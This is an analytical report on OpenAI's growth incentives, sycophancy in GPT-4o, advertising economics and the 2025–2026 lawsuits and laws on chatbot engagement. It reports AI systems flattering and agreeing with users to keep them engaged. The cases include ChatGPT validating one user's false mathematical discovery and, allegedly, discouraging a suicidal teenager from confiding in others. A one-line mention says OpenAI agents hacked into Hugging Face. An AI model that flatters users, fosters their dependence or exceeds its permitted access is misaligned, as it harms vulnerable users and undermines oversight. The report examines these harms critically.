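Altman announced in the same month that OpenAI would allow erotic conversations for verified adults. This would reverse a policy OpenAI adopted after a dispute over Replika, an AI companion app that ran on OpenAI's technology in 2020. Many users fell in love with their companions, and some were distraught when Replika began charging for erotic messages. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the underlying model and found that it sometimes answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with disturbing, detailed guidance. She and others thought letting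 Replika use the technology was risky. Colleagues replied that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

In 2025, OpenAI again appealed to the freedom of adults, this time to defend its own plan to allow erotica. The argument is serious, because erotic fiction is legal and popular, and most people who read it come to no harm. But a chatbot that replies, remembers the user and is available all night could foster dependence in ways that a novel can't.

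OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), published on 14 October, introduced a new group of researchers and other experts, including specialists in young people's use of social media and in digital treatments for depression and anxiety. They would advise OpenAI, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. They had already influenced its parental controls, including which ones to build first and the tone of its messages to parents. But OpenAI gave the council no power to stop a product. "We remain responsible for the decisions we make," it wrote. It also didn't promise to publish the council's advice or explain why it rejected any of it.

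After Altman announced the erotica feature, OpenAI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it would ask the council how erotica might affect users' wellbeing. Altman had not told his staff before the announcement, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

The council unanimously opposed the plan. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which also draws on the *Journal*, reports that the eight members warned that erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would almost certainly find a way to use it. One member, citing people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI continued the work. None of this comes from a published council opinion,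 so outsiders don't know exactly what the members recommended or whether any safeguards would have satisfied them.

At one point, OpenAI's age-prediction system wrongly classified about 12% of minors as adults. The Decoder reports about 100 million under-age weekly users, so the same error rate across all of them would have given about 12 million minors access to the adult version. OpenAI could reduce that number by treating more borderline users as minors, but this would restrict more adults. If, hypothetically, it cut the error among minors to 3% by wrongly classifying 10% of 800 million adults as teenagers, it would keep out another 9 million minors but put 80 million adults into the teenage version. A company trying to win users back would be reluctant to restrict so many adults.

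OpenAI first planned to release erotica for adults in ChatGPT in December 2025, then delayed it twice. OpenAI said in its January notice about GPT-4o that it was still making progress towards a ChatGPT for adults. In late March, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved erotica indefinitely, and a spokesperson confirmed that it was "on hold", according to Business Today (2026).

Wellbeing was one of several reasons OpenAI halted its plans for an adult chatbot. Employees and investors worried about dependence and about minors seeing explicit material, and OpenAI was refocusing on its main products. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reports that the company also struggled to get models that had previously avoided erotic content to produce it. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* adds that OpenAI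 wanted to wait for long-term research.

This is the clearest known case since the rollback in which OpenAI gave up a feature that might have increased use, partly because it might harm users. The council may have contributed to that decision, perhaps by supporting employees who already had doubts. But its unanimous opposition did not stop the work, and OpenAI shelved the plan only after investors had objected and the technical problems had mounted. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it would have shelved the plan because of the council's opposition alone.

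### Code Orange

While Altman was announcing warmer personalities in October 2025, Turley was telling staff that ChatGPT had a growth problem. He declared a "Code Orange" and wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He said the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite four employees with access to the company's Slack as their source for the quote about competition. OpenAI hasn't published the message or the memo.

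A goal of 5% looks modest beside ChatGPT's earlier growth of roughly 8% a month, from about 500 million weekly users in the spring to 800 million by October. Either growth had slowed sharply or OpenAI wanted 5% on top of what it already expected. Altman told employees the following February that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to The Decoder's summary of a CNBC report, which supports the first explanation.

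There is nothing wrong with wanting more daily users, and OpenAI could have attracted them with faster answers or better search. People had also made complaints about GPT-5 that had little to do with safety. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a 'code red'* lists complaints that it was worse at simple tasks, too cautious, and colder. Some people may have failed to connect with GPT-5 because it was less useful to them.

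Turley reportedly described the struggling model as the safer one, so staff knew that the changes that protected some users might be driving others away. They also had less than three months to meet a numerical growth target. An engineer choosing between two candidate models could see at once which one brought more people back each day. No leak or statement from that period describes a similar goal for wellbeing, such as a 10% reduction by the new year in the share of users who show heightened attachment.

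### Code red and "user signals"

On 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released a widely praised model, Altman raised the alert to "code red". In a memo, he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, people familiar with the document told Bloomberg (*OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In*, 2025). The *Wall Street Journal* obtained the memo and reported that he wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable, more personalised and able to answer a wider range of questions. To make room, OpenAI delayed work on advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse.

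OpenAI executives have publicly confirmed parts of this. Fortune (2025) reported that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, said at a conference that the code red was largely about speeding up improvement in particular areas of the models. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company uses such declarations to focus on one goal.

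Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report for the *Journal* that Altman told employees in a memo to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". This meant, they explain, relying more on training data that includes users' one-click feedback, rather than on professionals' evaluations of replies. This kind of signal had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Schechner and colleagues add that it had also significantly increased engagement, which internal dashboards measured by daily active users, and that Altman now believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst of its effects.

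Only the phrase "better use of user signals" is quoted from the memo. The explanation is the reporters' own, though they may have based it on the rest of the memo or on interviews. By itself, the phrase could also cover ratings that people give months later, which would fit OpenAI's promise to give weight to long-term satisfaction. Tangermann makes a much stronger claim in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, that OpenAI was pursuing engagement even if that made its models more sycophantic, but nothing quoted from the memo supports it.

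Tangermann reports another passage that makes the reporters' reading more plausible. Altman wrote that OpenAI "should be at the top of things like LM arena", a public website that ranks models by asking visitors which of two replies they prefer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that votes on the site, formerly called Chatbot Arena, showed a marked preference for agreeing with users' invalid moral claims. A company that trained its models to win such votes would have to guard against the bias that contributed to the April failure.

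OpenAI's later test scores don't show that the code red made ChatGPT worse for attached users. GPT-5.3 Instant, released three months after the memo, scored better than its predecessor on emotional reliance. But OpenAI published no sycophancy score for that period, and sycophancy is the trait click-based training would be most likely to increase.

"Training chatbots to engage with people and keep them coming back presented risks," Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries, adding that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong responded that the company builds ChatGPT to help people thrive and pays attention to return visits because they are a sign that it is useful. People do return to useful products, but training a product to bring them back can still be dangerous, so both claims can be true.

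### Growth figures in 2026

OpenAI publishes user counts when they reach round numbers, but what is known of its internal growth goals comes from leaks.

| Period | Figure | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Goal of 5% more daily active users by year end | Leak to Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
| End of 2025 | Goal of 1 billion weekly users, which OpenAI missed | Leak to the *Wall Street Journal* |
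| February 2026 | Growth of more than 10% a month | Leaked message from Altman, reported by CNBC |
| March 2026 | More than 900 million weekly users and 50 million subscribers | Company statement |
| August 2026 | More than 1 billion weekly users | Company statement |

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) reports the missed goal, summarising the *Journal*'s story. It adds that OpenAI had fallen short of several monthly sales targets and was still struggling to keep subscribers. Next Wave Wire's *Anthropic Rolls Out IPO, ChatGPT Surges Past 1 Billion Users* (2026) gives the March figures. OpenAI had evidently reached a billion weekly users by the end of August, up to eight months late. It says it tracks the return rate, but its public figures don't include it.

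A share listing could change what outsiders learn about OpenAI. On 8 June 2026, the company announced that it had confidentially submitted an S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," it wrote, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. OpenAI had not decided when to list and said it might be a while.

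The public can't see in a confidential filing which measures OpenAI uses to judge its business, but a public filing would probably include them, since consumer internet companies usually report active users and explain how they count them. If OpenAI did the same, investors would ask about any quarter in which daily users fell, even if they fell because OpenAI had made ChatGPT less habit-forming. OpenAI could prepare investors by reporting a measure of wellbeing alongside the user count and warning that the two may sometimes move in opposite directions.

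### Do subscriptions align OpenAI with its users?

OpenAI argued in August 2025 that it had no reason to maximise the time people spend in ChatGPT, because those who find it helpful subscribe. This argument is partly sound, since a subscriber pays the same fee whether she sends ten messages a month or a thousand, and OpenAI pays for the computing power each message uses. A subscriber who seldom uses ChatGPT is therefore more profitable than one who uses it heavily, if both keep paying.

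A subscription business has an incentive to keep people subscribed. In the earlier example, people spent 20 minutes a day with version A of ChatGPT and 35 with version B, but more of them later said that A had left them better off. With a flat fee, OpenAI earns nothing directly from B's extra 15 minutes, but it would still earn more from B if habit or attachment made people less likely to cancel. At $20 a month, the price of ChatGPT Plus, a subscriber who stays six months longer pays $120 more, whether they stay because ChatGPT helps them or because they would miss it.

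OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying customers, so people who thought of it as a friend had to subscribe to keep talking to it. OpenAI profited from their attachment, though it may not have wanted to. The cancellations reported in 2026 would have made such loyal customers more valuable.

The argument also applies directly to only about one in 18 users, since 50 million of the 900 million weekly users were subscribers. The rest were useful to OpenAI as possible subscribers and as evidence of growth, which investors' funding partly depended on. *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI had raised more than $185 billion since 2015, was not close to making a profit and would reportedly burn through more than $100 billion by 2029. According to Search Engine Land, OpenAI's internal forecasts suggested it needed roughly $200 billion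 in revenue by 2030 to become profitable. Earning all of that from $20-a-month subscriptions would take more than 830 million subscribers.

Turley told Heath that OpenAI was "a company that can afford to do these things", referring to measures such as overuse notifications. That was probably true of the notifications, but it would be harder to say of a change that lost ChatGPT a tenth of its users just before a share sale.

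### What advertising adds

Advertising became one of the ways to close the gap. Altman had once called the combination of advertising and AI "sort of uniquely unsettling", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI's 'Code Red' Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT*. During the code red, OpenAI postponed its advertising work, temporarily giving up revenue to make ChatGPT more popular. It announced an advertising test six weeks later and started it in February 2026.

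By 31 August, advertising was earning OpenAI revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year from tens of thousands of advertisers, according to its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI was extending sales across India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa. It could also still show ads to many more eligible users. Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* cites data suggesting that ads reached only 43.4% of them in the United States and 27.8% in Mexico.

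OpenAI argues that advertising serves people by paying for the free version. Benjamin Shomair, its vice-president of monetization, said that the company's mission "actually requires [us] to build an ad business", because far more people will use ChatGPT than will ever pay for it (AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*). If ChatGPT helps people, free access is a benefit, and without ads OpenAI might set tighter limits for those who can't afford a subscription.

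But advertising removes the sound part of the subscription argument, which is that every extra chat costs OpenAI money when users pay a flat fee. Most of OpenAI's campaigns now charge advertisers by the click or aim for a particular outcome, such as a sale. New Street Research, an analysis firm cited by Digiday, assumes that about 20% of chats carry ads this year and had estimated that a click brings in about $5, though it warns that this estimate may be too high. If people click on 1% of the ads they see, 100 chats would contain 20 ads and produce 0.2 clicks, worth $1, so each chat would earn a cent on average. OpenAI would then make money each time a free user started another chat, as long as the chat cost less than a cent to run.

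The incentive from advertising is still small, though it may grow much larger. A billion dollars a year from more than a billion weekly users is less than a dollar each, compared with $240 a year from a Plus subscriber. Advertising at its August rate would have made up about 4% of OpenAI's March revenue of $2 billion. New Street expects commercial chats to rise from 45.9 billion this year to nearly 380 billion in 2030, while the share of chats with ads rises only from 20% to 28%. If commercial chats are the ones that carry ads, the total number of chats would have to grow almost sixfold. These are an outside firm's forecasts, not OpenAI's goals, but they show how much investors' hopes for advertising depend on people chatting more.

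Advertisers on ChatGPT have a lot to gain from reaching people who are choosing software or planning a renovation, but probably little from reaching someone who is talking about loneliness. OpenAI may therefore have more reason to attract shoppers than to keep lonely people talking. A social media feed is different because it can place an advertisement after almost any post.

OpenAI's advertising system uses a language model to interpret what a person wants over several turns of a conversation, according to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026). A longer conversation could give it more information to use. Someone who starts by describing a break-up may be asking about flats, loans or a holiday ten messages later. Financial services grew from 2% of US spending on ChatGPT ads in April to 13% in September, and people often look for a loan when they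 are under strain.

Shomair said that OpenAI puts user trust first, value to users second and value to advertisers third, and that it has refused things its advertising partners wanted. He said this after Anthropic mocked ads in chatbots in its Super Bowl commercials. In one, a man asks his therapist for advice and the therapist promotes a dating site. Shomair replied that ChatGPT's answers are separate from its ads and that the ads don't influence them.

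His ranking deals with conflicts between users and advertisers, but it doesn't settle conflicts between users and OpenAI itself. OpenAI could earn more from version B of ChatGPT than from version A without any advertiser asking for anything improper. OpenAI would only have to see in an A/B test that version B raised revenue per free user, and then release it.

A daily limit on the number of ads each person sees would weaken this incentive. If the limit were three and a free user reached it by lunchtime, further chats that day would cost OpenAI money and earn nothing from ads, as a subscriber's chats do, so OpenAI would gain nothing that day from keeping the person talking. OpenAI would not need to collect new data to apply the limit, because it already estimates for advertisers how often the average person has seen their ads, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads New Call-To-Actions,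 Business Agents Expand, More Audience Metrics & More*.

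## Whether courts and regulators can hold OpenAI to its statements

Every US state has a consumer protection law against deceptive business practices, and an attorney general can usually enforce it without finding a customer who relied on the false claim. If OpenAI says it doesn't optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and its internal records show it does, a state could sue over the statement. By late November 2026, at least eleven states had sued OpenAI, but most challenged its claims about safety and the way ChatGPT behaves, not its claims about people's time.

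### Facts and puffery

Consumer protection law covers claims that a reasonable customer could take as fact, but mostly not "puffery", which is praise of one's own product that is too vague or exaggerated to rely on. In 2000, a US appeals court applied this distinction to the Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." The court held that the slogan alone was puffery, but that it became a factual claim when the company ran it alongside advertisements comparing its sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's. Papa John's still won, because Pizza Hut hadn't proved that the claim affected what people bought. That case was between competitors under federal law, but courts make a similar distinction in consumer cases.

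"We help you thrive" is probably puffery, because people disagree about what thriving is and OpenAI presents it as a goal. A state could prove that thousands of users had become lonelier without proving the statement false. It would have a better chance if OpenAI tied the phrase to a checkable claim, such as that most users feel less lonely after three months.

Evidence can disprove a company's claim that it does not measure success by time spent. OpenAI's August 2025 wording was looser than that, but its January 2026 promise not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT is much easier to test. OpenAI would break that promise if it chose a model in a launch review because it kept people chatting longer, or if it used a reward signal based on conversation length. Merely recording minutes on a dashboard would not break it, and neither would the October 2025 goal of 5% more daily active users, because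 the promise covers only time.

Half-truths can count as deception, so a state could argue that the promise misleads people even if it is literally true. A parent, for example, might take it to mean that OpenAI doesn't try to get her son to return to ChatGPT every day. But OpenAI has a good answer, because it said openly in August 2025 that it pays attention to whether people return. The state would also have to show that the promise was important enough to affect people's choices.

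OpenAI's July 2026 commitment to put teen safety first, even when that conflicts with other goals, is harder to classify. It sounds like a slogan, but company records can show whether OpenAI ranked teen safety above its other goals. If OpenAI had knowingly released a model that was worse for teenagers because it brought more of them back to ChatGPT, a court might treat the commitment as false.

States can also avoid the puffery problem by alleging that a practice is unfair. Florida law, for example, covers practices that offend public policy and are "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers". Such a case depends on what the state can prove about ChatGPT's design and effects, and much less on how OpenAI describes its aims.

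### Florida's complaint

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It sued five OpenAI entities and Altman personally on ten counts, including deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence and strict liability, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint* (2026) that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users "hooked into conversations by any means, regardless of truth". The office claims that longer conversations give OpenAI more training data, lead people to buy more expensive subscriptions and raise the company's market value.

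Florida's main example is Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT persuaded over several weeks that he had made a mathematical discovery. ChatGPT told him he would need a paid plan to develop the theory, and he upgraded immediately. Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. This is strong evidence of sycophancy in one conversation, and it shows how sycophancy could earn OpenAI money, but it doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI intended the sycophancy.

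The state also cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how often "yes" was the right answer.

Florida calls sycophancy a feature that OpenAI designed to manipulate people. Public information about the April 2025 update suggests that OpenAI acted less deliberately, rewarding the model for clicks and then overriding its testers' doubts. Florida might not need to prove a deliberate plan to win on unfairness or negligence, but proving one would make its case much more serious.

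Florida quotes OpenAI's April 2025 admission that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". It connects this to several people who died or were harmed after using GPT-4o, including Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself that month. But Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before OpenAI finished releasing the update it was apologising for. The admission therefore doesn't describe the version he used. (Altman's remark that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic is more useful to the state, because it also covers the late-March version.)

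Florida's deception case rests on OpenAI's marketing of ChatGPT as reliable, trustworthy and safe for teenagers. The state's factual allegations leave out OpenAI's statements about attention, including the August 2025 passage about time and clicks and the January 2026 promise. This is a sensible choice because a dangerous reply to a child is easier to prove than a hidden performance measure.

### The suits of October and November 2026

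On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Arizona's attorney general is a Democrat and the other seven are Republicans.

Arizona's allegations conflict most directly with what OpenAI says about attention. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud* reports that the state accuses OpenAI of concealing features that make ChatGPT "extraordinarily agreeable" and "uniquely sycophantic", and of designing it to draw people in deeper and maximise the time they spend there. The attorney general, Kris Mayes, said in a press release quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026) that OpenAI had engineered ChatGPT "to maximize compulsive use among minors". If Arizona proved that OpenAI was maximising time spent after January 2026, it would also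 prove OpenAI's promise false.

Idaho links deception and engagement differently, alleging that OpenAI's safety claims led people to trust and depend on ChatGPT more, and that this "deepened trust and dependence" increased its user base, engagement and revenue, as quoted in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*. On this theory, OpenAI gained engagement through deception, so Idaho could make its case without showing that anyone designed ChatGPT to be hard to stop using.

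All eight states accuse OpenAI of misleading people about safety. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports that the suits also accuse it of designing ChatGPT to encourage emotional dependence. Nebraska relies partly on its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. That law regulates features that encourage children to use a service more often or for longer, so it fits a complaint about engagement better than a general ban on deception does. In the passages that the states and the press have publicised, the states challenge OpenAI's assurances about safety but do not quote its statements about time spent on ChatGPT.

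Oregon sued OpenAI on 17 November, asking for at least $2.035 billion. Legal Reader's *Oregon Sues OpenAI for Endangering Child and Misleading Parents* quotes the state's allegation that ChatGPT engages children in a "frictionless, affirming manner" and "prioritizes their preferences to keep them engaged". Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) reports that the complaint also quotes Altman as saying that "people rely on ChatGPT too much" and that this "feels really bad to me". Oregon uses the remark as evidence that OpenAI knew about the problem, without claiming that he was lying, so a candid statement of concern can hurt a company in court more than a vague boast.

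Oregon based the sum it seeks on the number of young Oregonians who use ChatGPT or have access to it, Freedom Bunker reports, citing a local broadcaster. The sum is therefore not an estimate of harm to particular children. Oregon's attorney general said no specific incident in the state had led him to sue, according to KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

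California had sued a day earlier over the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. The case could affect how courts treat OpenAI's broader promises, although it isn't about wellbeing. California calls the company's assurances about safety and security deceptive, according to the Associated Press report *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If a judge decides that such assurances are specific enough to be false, other states may make the same argument about OpenAI's assurances about its users' interests.

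### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responded to the October suits by saying it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding to them. It cited parental controls and break reminders, and said it wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". It also said teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, according to KSAT's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). It gave Oregon a nearly identical reply.

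OpenAI cites average use of only 15 minutes in its defence. That is some evidence against Arizona's claim that ChatGPT promotes compulsive use among minors, but the claim could still be true of a small group who use it for hours. Because OpenAI relies on the average, the states have a reason to ask for the whole distribution. Their lawyers can do so during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side has to hand over relevant records.

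OpenAI can also argue that the suits concern an older product. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* notes that all the October allegations may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced its version for teenagers. The states doubt that the new version is safer. Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, rated the new version an "unacceptable risk" in October after finding that it offered no resources in 25% of more than 200 tests that called for a crisis response. If the product has improved, a state can still seek penalties for earlier conduct but would find it harder to justify an order to change the current design.

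The day after the October filings, Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) noted that no court had established the allegations. As of December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on the merits of any of the state cases, including Florida's.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the private suits

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. Their complaint, which Florida quotes at length, alleges that ChatGPT discussed suicide with their son over a long period, helped him plan it and offered to help him write a note. When he wrote that he wanted to leave something out so that someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT allegedly asked him not to and suggested making their conversation "the first place where someone actually sees you". If the quotation is accurate, the model encouraged a boy in danger to confide in it instead of the people around him.

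The Raines argue that GPT-4o was a defective product. Under California law, a design can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits compared with a feasible alternative. They object to features including a memory that collected personal details, human-like expressions of empathy and heightened sycophancy, which they say OpenAI designed to foster psychological dependence. A safer alternative might end a conversation about suicide or alert someone. In an amended October 2025 complaint, they alleged that OpenAI had weakened its rules on self-harm before their son's death so that ChatGPT would keep such conversations going.

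OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had shown signs of suicide risk before he used it, and that he had broken its terms of use, which required parental consent and banned bypassing its safeguards. The referrals offer limited reassurance, because a model can recommend a hotline a hundred times and still give dangerous replies in between. The earlier signs of risk matter for causation, because the parents have to show that GPT-4o's design contributed to their son's death, which is harder than showing that its replies were bad.

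OpenAI might also dispute that a chatbot is a product, or argue that its replies are protected speech. A federal judge in Florida faced both arguments in May 2025, in a case against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots. She let the suit proceed, treating the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas in its conversations. A California court doesn't have to follow her, but complaints about memory, sycophancy and prompts to keep chatting fit fairly well into her category of design claims.

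The Raines' case can't directly test OpenAI's statements about users' time and attention. The company published them only after Adam's death, so they couldn't have misled him. A jury could also find GPT-4o defective without deciding why OpenAI built it as it did. The parents' claims about engagement would help their case mainly by suggesting a motive.

Other families and users have brought similar cases. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*, plaintiffs filed seven in California courts in early November 2025, and the estate of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had fed the delusions that led her son to kill her. Redmond (2026) reports in *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* that a 49-year-old Pennsylvania woman sued in March 2026 over severe psychiatric harm she attributes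 to prolonged conversations with ChatGPT. By October there were dozens of private suits. Like the states' claims, these are allegations, and no court is known to have found that GPT-4o was defective or caused a death.

A trial could make OpenAI's internal records public. When Elon Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in May 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had to read entries from his private diary to the jury, and Florida quoted the diary in its complaint a few weeks later. Those entries concerned money and OpenAI's nonprofit status. The GPT-4o suits are not known to have made public any internal document showing how OpenAI weighed return rates against safety, and no public trial date is known for the Raine case. If the parties settle before trial, such documents may never become public.

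### Laws on engagement and dependence

Some newer laws directly regulate how chatbots treat people who use them for companionship. Most of these laws require a reminder, and few require the company to learn anything about its users.

| Law | Duty concerning use or dependence | What the company must measure or report |
|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025 | Tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours of continuing use | Nothing about wellbeing |
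| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Remind known minors to take a break "at least every three hours for continuing companion chatbot interactions" | From July 2027, the number of crisis referrals each year |
| Washington's HB 2225, in force from January 2027 | Take reasonable measures against manipulative techniques that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot, such as excessive praise or prompts to return for companionship | No measure of dependence |
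| China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026 (duties from the December 2025 draft) | Do not make replacing social contact or inducing dependence a design goal; remind users to pause after two hours | Users' emotions and degree of dependence |

SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. ChatGPT probably qualifies, although the law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

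An earlier version of the bill would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to keep a chatbot from encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates", but California's legislature removed that clause. The clause would have made it a legal question for OpenAI whether ChatGPT encouraged return visits. It was perhaps too broad, since better answers also encourage people to use a chatbot more.

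The remaining reminder will reach few people. OpenAI says fewer than 2% of teenagers chat for more than three hours without a break. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for 20 minutes nine times a day also spends three hours on it, but may never see the reminder.

California will be the first US state to require companies like OpenAI to report a figure on users' distress, an annual count of crisis referrals. The count will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that more users are in danger or that ChatGPT has become better at recognising those who are. It also leaves out people who are lonely or dependent but never mention suicide.

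Washington's law comes much closer to covering the behaviour at issue here, because praise that keeps a child attached to a chatbot could violate it even if the praise is true. Regulators would still need to decide when praise is excessive. OpenAI's tests of emotional reliance and its stricter standards for teenagers could help it comply, but the law doesn't require the company to publish the test scores.

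China's draft went furthest on measurement, requiring providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so the rules don't require it to do this. Such a duty also reduces privacy, because a company can't assess every user's dependence without closely monitoring private conversations.

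### Inquiries that ask for OpenAI's records

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they make money from engagement and how they measure, test for and monitor harm to children and teenagers. The commission can require answers without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The order doesn't oblige OpenAI to measure anything new, and the public sees the answers only if the commission publishes them.

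In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, citing at least six deaths. They asked for stronger safety tests and independent audits for sycophancy. Such an audit could have supplied the sycophancy scores missing from OpenAI's 2026 system cards, but the letter had no legal force, and OpenAI could decline its requests.

On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a legally enforceable subpoena on behalf of a coalition of 42 states, Harvey (2026) reports in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. It demands records on sycophancy and on how OpenAI keeps users engaged, and ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users* adds that it covers user retention. Of all these efforts, the subpoena is the most likely to show officials whether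 OpenAI's teams chose models by how long users spent in ChatGPT or how often they returned. It covers only existing records, so if OpenAI never surveyed users about their lives, it will have no results to hand over.

A settlement or court order could newly require OpenAI to measure user wellbeing. In August 2026, Meta settled claims by nearly every state over teenagers' use of social media. Oregon's $125 million part of the settlement limits how long children can use Instagram and Facebook each day, blocks access overnight and stops notifications during school hours, according to the Oregon Attorney General's *AG takes action against Open AI* (2026). The states suing OpenAI could ask for similar limits. They could also ask for terms the Meta settlement doesn't appear to include, such as requiring OpenAI to survey a random sample of ChatGPT users every year, have an outside auditor check the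 results, and publish them.
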